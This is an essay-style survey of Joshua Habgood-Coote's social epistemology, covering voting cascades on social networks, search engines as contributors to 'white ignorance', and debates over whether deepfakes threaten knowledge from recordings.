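Habgood-Coote suggests that highly connected sites such as Facebook may expose each user to more news but also let false stories sweep through the network, though he says this would need more evidence. He draws on a model from the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which a group votes on a yes-or-no question and each member has one private clue. For illustration, say there are 101 members and each clue is right 70% of the time. In a secret ballot, the majority will be wrong less than once in 10,000 votes. If members instead vote aloud, one after another, and the first two say yes, the third should say yes even if her own clue points to no,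 because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so the whole group follows the first two. A late voter is now right about 84% of the time, up from 70% alone, but the group is also right only about 84% of the time.

The other conflicts involve justice. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wants the internet to provide a common forum where citizens meet opposing views. Habgood-Coote, following the philosopher Nancy Fraser, replies that in an unequal society a single forum can make exclusion worse, so minorities also need spaces of their own. Publicly shaming people who share false stories might make users' beliefs more accurate on average, but it may also silence marginalised users, who often face harsher consequences for mistakes. He concludes that settling such conflicts requires appealing to ethics, and that no design is neutral.

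In *Critical Social Epistemology of Social Media and Epistemic Virtues*, Schwengerer (2024) argues that better users could resolve some conflicts between a social media site's goals. If users were slower to make up their minds, a site could keep them highly connected without a rush to agreement. If they read carefully, a site could allow anonymity, which protects vulnerable users, while limiting the harm from misinformation. Schwengerer concedes that minorities will still need their own spaces, because few users are virtuous enough to make those spaces unnecessary.

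One of Habgood-Coote's examples shows how hard it is to improve users' habits through design. Before the 2020 US election, Twitter began prompting people to add a comment when they reposted something, hoping to make them think. But 45% of the additional comments were a single word, and Twitter dropped the change in December. This doesn't refute Schwengerer's proposal, which includes long-term education as well as prompts like this.

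### Search engines and white ignorance

In a 2024 paper on search engines, Habgood-Coote looks at how a technology can add to existing ignorance. He starts from the philosopher Charles Mills, who argued in *The Racial Contract* (1997) that modern Western states rest on an unwritten agreement among white people to treat everyone else as less than full persons. Benefiting from this agreement is uncomfortable for people who believe in human equality, so, according to Mills, it comes with habits and institutions that hide it.

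Habgood-Coote uses "white ignorance" for this whole social system, which misleads people of every race. It spreads falsehoods and demeaning images, and it also influences what people are curious about. For example, Mills pointed out that Locke never wrote a stirring letter about the treatment of Native Americans.

Habgood-Coote proposes that a search engine classifies information by topic, as a library does. Classifying is harder for a search engine than for a library, because new pages appear all the time and a search for "courgettes grow UK" could be about how to grow them or where they grow best. Some philosophers instead treat a search engine as a testifier, which tells you things as a person might. Habgood-Coote finds this strained, because people often type in a few words instead of a question, and they get back a ranked list of links instead of an answer.

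A classification can go wrong even if everything in it is true. For example, a library shelf marked "Britain" might hold only books about England. Each book may be accurate, relevant and well written, but the shelf leaves out Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the places that Britain colonised. A reader who relied on it would get a distorted idea of Britain.

Habgood-Coote applies this to examples that the information scholar Safiya Noble collected in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018). In 2011 and 2012, a Google search for "black girls" returned pornographic sites. The main fault here is that Google treated Black girls and women as a topic within pornography, not that the sites made false claims. In 2013, when Noble typed "why are black women so", Google suggested "angry", "loud" and "mean". Such suggestions steer curiosity in the way Mills described. A 2015 search for "black on white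 crimes" led to white supremacist sites that hid their purpose. These sites did spread falsehoods, and appearing on Google's first page made them look credible.

When Habgood-Coote repeated some of the searches in the summer of 2022, "black girls" no longer brought up mainly pornography, and Google offered no suggestions for "why are black women so". But about half of the first page of results for the French "filles noires" was still pornographic, and Microsoft's Bing completed the question about Black women with "masculine", "sassy" and "obese". He concludes that Google has probably patched the problem instead of fixing it. He acknowledges that Noble's examples cannot show how common such results were, and neither can his own checks.

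Habgood-Coote agrees that algorithms pick up prejudices from the people whose data they learn from, but he thinks this algorithmic bias is only part of the explanation for these results. He rejects the idea that they are random glitches, because similar results keep coming back after local repairs. Users' searches explain some of the results, but Google chose to let those searches influence what people see, along with advertising and websites' efforts to climb the rankings. He also thinks that looking for racist employees is not enough.

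Habgood-Coote argues that search engines are racist technologies, in the sense used by the philosophers Shen-yi Liao and Bryce Huebner. Search results are biased in the same direction as the wider system of racial oppression, and search engines depend on users and websites shaped by that system and help to maintain it. This changes how we should rank their mistakes. For one person looking something up, a link to a white supremacist site might be no worse than a link to out-of-date statistics, but if search engines are part of white ignorance, the first link is much worse because it adds to a pattern of ignorance that already harms people. Habgood-Coote recommends better human moderation in the short term, but thinks the real remedy is to dismantle the system of white ignorance.

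The French and Bing results support his claim that the problem goes beyond a few bad searches. But they don't show how much white ignorance adds to an explanation based on advertising, users' habits and careless design, since he counts all of these among the ways it works. He says that once we accept that white ignorance exists, we shouldn't be surprised that any given part of our information system contributes to it. This makes the diagnosis hard to test on search engines alone.

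While he was finishing the paper, companies began building large language models into their search engines. He noted the evidence of racial and gender bias in these models, but left open what problems they would cause in search. The models also make his comparison with a library harder to defend, because a search engine that replies in full sentences is much more like someone telling you something.

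## Deepfakes and the "epistemic apocalypse"

From 2018, journalists, lawyers and philosophers began to warn that deepfakes would soon make it impossible to believe anything on a screen. Franklin Foer wrote in *The Atlantic* about the collapse of reality, and others wrote about an "infopocalypse". In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote collects these warnings under the name "epistemic apocalypse narrative". He finds three claims in it:

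- deepfakes will have terrible effects on how people gain and share knowledge;
- they have no historical precedent;
- the solutions to them are technological.

He rejects all three, but he doesn't think deepfakes are harmless. He expects people to read him that way, and replies that we should ask how to organise the making and sharing of recordings instead of asking "are deepfakes bad?"

He uses "deepfake" for any video made with both recording technology and deep learning, whether or not it misleads anyone. Even a picture taken by a camera with deep-learning autofocus counts. He accepts this odd result because the usual definition, which requires an intention to deceive, would exclude famous examples such as BuzzFeed's fake video of Barack Obama.

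### Why video might be special

The argument Habgood-Coote takes most seriously is in Regina Rini's *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020). Most of what we know about public events comes from testimony, and Rini thinks recordings help keep it honest. She calls them an "epistemic backstop" because they both correct false testimony and discourage it. In 1974, for example, Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from his own office showed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. But Rini thinks it matters more that people speak more carefully about public events because they know somebody may have been filming.

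In Rini's view, recordings can do this only if they aren't just more testimony. She once saw a painting of an ancient temple in Sicily that didn't match her memory of the place. A photograph settled the matter because the painter, unlike the camera, could change the view to improve the composition. When you learn something from a painting, you rely on the painter's honesty and skill, but a photograph can show you a dog in the background that the photographer never noticed. Rini thinks video works the same way, so that watching a recording is close to seeing the event yourself.

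Once viewers know that anyone could have faked a video, they have to trust whoever made it or judge how likely it is to be fake, so the video becomes something like one more person's word. Rini is less worried that fakes will fool people than that people will stop trusting genuine recordings. She imagines a tape from the 2020 US election campaign on which Donald Trump seems to collude with Russian intelligence. Trump says it is a deepfake, and Rini, who is no fan of his, admits that she would have serious doubts about the tape too. As more people learn about deepfakes, the guilty can more easily dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend".

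Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry. Dan Cavedon-Taylor's introduction to a collection of *Synthese* papers on deepfakes explains this with Fallis's example of coral snakes, whose coloured bands are a sign of venom. If harmless snakes with similar bands multiply, the bands tell you less. Fallis borrows his definition from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A video carries the information that an event happened if and only if

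P(video | event) > P(video | no event),

and it carries more information the more these probabilities differ.

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a minister took a bribe, and that a video appearing to show it has a 50% chance of turning up if he did and a 1% chance if he didn't. Seeing the video should raise your confidence to about 85%. If easily made fakes increase the 1% to 10%, the same video should raise it to only about 36%.

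Habgood-Coote points out that this is a change of degree and doesn't think it supports the idea that we are losing touch with a common reality. Rini's argument would support that idea, because she thinks videos become a different kind of source. But a change of degree can be very large. Fallis himself says in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) that if deepfakes are cheap and easy to make, videos will be no better evidence than drawings.

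### Relying on a practice

Habgood-Coote replies to Rini that we don't have to choose between seeing for ourselves and trusting one particular person. Often we rely on many people, none of whom we could name. Sanford Goldberg calls this diffuse epistemic reliance, and Habgood-Coote had already used Goldberg's work in the study of mathematicians he wrote with Fenner Tanswell.

You can't blame a kitchen thermometer for a wrong reading, but its readings are worth something only because people designed, built and maintained it properly. When you trust it, you rely on those people as well as on the object. According to Goldberg, your belief about the temperature is justified if they followed appropriate norms and unjustified if they didn't, even when the reading happens to be right.

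Habgood-Coote applies this to cameras. His argument has four steps:

1. When we learn from a recording, we rely on the social practices of filming, editing and sharing, and on the norms that govern them.
2. People already break these norms. They edit videos misleadingly, present them out of context, or change their speed.
3. We can still get good reasons for our beliefs from a practice whose norms people sometimes break, as long as the breaches aren't catastrophic.
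4. Passing off a fabricated video as real is another breach. It makes recordings less reliable, but we still learn from them in the same way as before.

The philosopher Dominic Lopes had similarly argued that digital photography made manipulation easy without causing a catastrophe, because news photographers regard doctoring pictures as unprofessional and punish it.

Much depends on what counts as catastrophic. Habgood-Coote notes that Goldberg has no account of practices whose norms people only partly follow, and he offers his own view simply as the reasonable one. Someone could accept everything he says about thermometers and still think deepfakes break the norms so badly that nobody should rely on video. He answers that faking was so common in the past that this person would also have to doubt recordings in general.

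He also suggests in a footnote that losing the backstop might not be such a disaster. If several sources of testimony can check one another, we may not need a different kind of source to check them all.

### A long history of faking

In the 1860s, William Mumler used multiple exposures to make photographs of "spirits", which seem to have convinced a significant part of the public. After his trial for fraud in 1869, a columnist in the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" The columnist imagined a fake picture of the preacher Henry Ward Beecher in a woman's arms, and worried about private reputations and future historians.

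Eugène Appert, a portrait photographer, faked pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that held the city for two months in 1871. He photographed the streets, posed actors separately, and replaced their heads with those of real communards. Then he painted in smoke and blood. Habgood-Coote compares this to face-swapping. In a January 2023 essay for a Cardiff University blog, *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography*, he says the pictures seem to have convinced much of the French public. In *Synthese*, he says more cautiously that it isn't clear whether people thought they were genuine.

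In 1884, the engraver Stephen Horgan wrote that newspapers altered all photographs to some degree before printing them. Film-makers used toy boats to fake footage of naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898. In the 1920s, the *New York Evening Graphic* printed staged composite pictures, many of them sexualised images of women. Habgood-Coote sees these pictures as a precedent for deepfake pornography.

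The historian Andie Tucher explains how faking became disreputable. In the 1880s, American reporters often added false details for colour, and "fake" was a neutral word for this. By the late 1890s, they had built a professional identity around reporting facts, and "fake" had become an insult. News photographers then did the same, appealing to the camera's objectivity and their own commitment to truth, and calling colleagues who manipulated pictures "fakers". Faking continued, as the *Graphic* shows, but it now broke the profession's rules.

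Habgood-Coote thinks American illustrated newspapers of the 1880s and 1890s are perhaps our best historical model for a world full of deepfakes. If the pessimists were right, he says, readers should have become generally sceptical of newspaper photographs. Instead, photographers argued among themselves and changed their norms. This is good evidence that a profession can reform itself, but weaker evidence about the readers, who may have distrusted the pictures or been fooled by them for those twenty years.

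Rini had expected an objection from history. She discusses the fake fairy photographs that took in Arthur Conan Doyle and the comrades that Stalin had airbrushed out of pictures, and gives four reasons why deepfakes are more threatening:

- moving recordings grip people more than still ones;
- fakers can quickly produce a new video to suit any dispute;
- they can flood the public with conflicting videos;
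- people could live with faked photographs partly because video was there to check them.

Habgood-Coote doesn't answer these reasons one by one. His historical account counts against the idea that video deterred people from faking photographs, since news photographers were already policing fakes around 1900, when few people had film cameras and film-makers were faking as well. But it doesn't address how quickly and in what numbers deepfakes can be made, because Appert needed actors, a studio and a paintbrush to make his fakes.

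In *The politics of past and future*, Megan Hyska points to another difference between photographs and video. Citing Habgood-Coote, she agrees that professional norms help explain why people trust documentary photographs, but she thinks people trusted video mainly because it was hard to fake. If she is right, easy faking removes most of the basis for that trust, and new norms for video would have to support much more of it than the old ones did.

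### Technochauvinism and social remedies

Habgood-Coote blames the focus on technological solutions partly on technochauvinism, a term he takes from Meredith Broussard. He uses it for the habit of recasting social problems as technical ones, overrating what machines can do, and overlooking the people who design and run them. People with this habit discuss software for detecting deepfakes instead of asking why so many people distrust the media, assume that fakes are more realistic than they are, and forget the skilled people who make the good ones. He also blames the post-truth narrative he had criticised earlier, since writers on deepfakes imagine a golden age of honest recordings and mostly want to defend established news organisations.

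This isn't fair to Rini. Habgood-Coote cites her as one of the writers who hope for a technological fix, but on the page he cites she argues that detection software probably won't solve the problem, because fakers can train their systems to get past it and corrections rarely reach as many people as the original fake.

His own remedies are social. He suggests turning "deepfake" into a term of criticism, as photographers did with "fake". He also suggests removing the financial incentives for deepfake pornography, banning forums that share it, and taking down open-source tools. He draws on his interest in knowledge-how here, because making convincing fakes takes practical skill, which a society can make harder to learn.

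Habgood-Coote thinks the most serious harms from deepfakes will probably fall on women and racialised minorities. In his view, the main danger of pornographic deepfakes is that they work as sexist propaganda by treating women's faces and bodies as interchangeable, not that they convince anyone that an actress has made a pornographic film. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, argues instead that making pornography from someone's likeness requires her consent, and that without it she is wronged and has a claim against its production. Benn's account better explains why a particular woman can complain about a particular video, even one that hardly anybody sees.

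Habgood-Coote also expects deepfakes to help spread white supremacist propaganda. He draws on Charles Mills's work on ignorance here, as he later did when writing about search engines. One of his examples is Shudu, a Black "virtual influencer" on Instagram whose creator is a white man. He adds that recordings can misrepresent people without anyone faking them. Until the 1980s, manufacturers designed photographic film to reproduce white skin accurately, and it often left darker faces in shadow.

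### What has changed since 2022

Habgood-Coote submitted the article in June 2022, and the deepfakes he describes in it are terrible. Volodymyr Zelensky's head sits off-centre on his neck, Vladimir Putin's teeth appear and disappear, and Elon Musk's lips don't match his words. The convincing Tom Cruise videos relied on a skilled impersonator. In the Cardiff essay, he calls the technology a disappointment and says that the highest-profile deepfake so far was an act that came fourth on *America's Got Talent*. That spring, he told the University of Leeds that a convincing deepfake took expertise, many images and a lot of computing power. He did accept that perfect fakes might soon be possible.

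This evidence is now out of date. In *Deepfakes and Democracy*, Cavedon-Taylor (2025) says that competently made deepfakes are nearly indistinguishable from real recordings, and that fake voices are already completely indistinguishable. He cites a 2019 scam in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone and persuaded an employee who knew him to transfer $243,000. The scam happened before Habgood-Coote wrote, so his focus on bad videos already left out convincing fake voices. A successful scam shows that a fake voice can fool someone who isn't expecting one, but not how often this works or how well people detect fakes when warned.

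Deepfakes have also become easier to make. In 2025, Cavedon-Taylor still thought good ones took specialist knowledge. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, a September 2026 survey, describes attackers using off-the-shelf tools and material their target has already made public. It also notes that generating a fake costs less than thoroughly authenticating a recording.

Deepfakes have had smaller political effects than many people feared, but there are many documented cases of harm to women. Habgood-Coote expected roughly this pattern. Cavedon-Taylor finds no evidence that deepfakes have significantly affected any election. In 2023, Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign used fake pictures of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the government's chief medical adviser during the pandemic, and DeSantis still lost the Republican nomination to Trump. A study of similar attempts in ten other countries that year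 also found little effect. The women harmed include "Jodie", a British woman who discovered that a close friend from university had put deepfakes of her online.

But Cavedon-Taylor's explanation for the lack of political damage isn't reassuring. He thinks politics in many countries is already so full of spin and lies that voters don't much notice one more dubious video. If so, deepfakes have done little damage to elections because people already trust so little, not because good norms protected them. Election results are also a poor test of Rini's main worry, that people will slowly lose trust in recordings.

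The new evidence defeats Habgood-Coote's claims that deepfakes are crude and hard to make. It also weakens his hope of making the necessary skills scarcer, since off-the-shelf tools now supply much of what's needed. It doesn't affect the history of faked photographs, his view about who suffers most, or his account of diffuse reliance, which is about how we learn from any recording. Better fakes may also matter less than they seem to. In *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, Sorell (2022) argues that whether people believe visual misinformation doesn't necessarily depend on its technical quality.

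His claim that deepfakes are not catastrophic is harder to judge. He points out that we could still learn from recordings in earlier periods of widespread faking, but this supports his claim only if faking today isn't much worse. Someone could decide that anonymous clips on social media are worthless as evidence and still trust a news photograph from 1950.

Enough deepfakes might also prevent us from gaining knowledge from genuine videos. Taylor Matthews, in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, compares deepfakes to a famous example in which a man driving through an area full of fake barns happens to look at the only real one and thinks "that's a barn". He is right, but many philosophers say he doesn't know it, because he could easily have looked at a fake. Matthews thinks the same can happen with a genuine video among deepfakes, though he doesn't think a single fake is enough.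 If he is right, a gradual increase in fakes could eventually leave us without knowledge from some videos, even though we rely on them in the same way as before.

### Norms without a profession

Tucher's photographers had names, employers and reputations to lose, but someone who posts a deepfake anonymously may risk none of these. Cavedon-Taylor says reformers can appeal to politicians' duty to their voters, but that people who make deepfakes to disrupt elections have no similar duty, especially if they live abroad and dislike democracy. Simply telling such people that faking is wrong is unlikely to stop them.

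Habgood-Coote's best reply is that norms can also apply to the people who share, host and watch recordings. In 2014, Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing to expose Twitter accounts that falsely claimed to belong to Black people, which they could do without the impostors' co-operation. Keith Raymond Harris makes a similar point about viewers in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*. He argues that a video is strong evidence if it comes from a reputable news organisation but weak evidence if it comes from an anonymous account, however realistic it looks. But Harris warns that even crude fakes fool people who trust the wrong sources.

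Banning forums has a mixed record. Reddit banned its deepfake community in early 2018, but the number of deepfakes kept growing. Rini reports that the security firm Deeptrace found 15,000 deepfakes online in the summer of 2019, nearly double the number from earlier that year, and that 96% were pornographic. The ban may still have slowed the growth.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, are more optimistic, and compare deepfakes to animal mimicry. If harmless snakes with warning colours became too common, predators would ignore the colours and the mimics would lose their protection. Similarly, if deepfakes were everywhere, people would stop believing them. This might discourage fraudsters, but it would help anyone who wants the public to distrust all recordings. It also doesn't resolve Rini's worry, since she fears that same distrust.

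Norms for makers also do little about the liar's dividend, because a liar can dismiss a real recording as fake without making anything. False accusations of fakery have already done damage. In late 2018, Gabon's president Ali Bongo appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of sight for months. Some opponents said it was a deepfake, and Rini reports that the accusation contributed to a failed coup, although the video was probably real.

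Habgood-Coote doesn't discuss the liar's dividend in his article, and his proposal to make "deepfake" a term of criticism could worsen it. He argued in 2018 that politicians use "fake news" to dismiss accurate reports, and they could use "deepfake" in the same way to dismiss genuine footage.

Relying on reputable sources also has a drawback. Rini notes that phone videos of police brutality against Black people in the US have helped marginalised groups confront a public that didn't believe them. The people who film these videos usually have no news organisation to vouch for them. If a video is only as credible as its source, these people, who belong to the groups Habgood-Coote most wants to protect, may lose one of their best ways of being believed.
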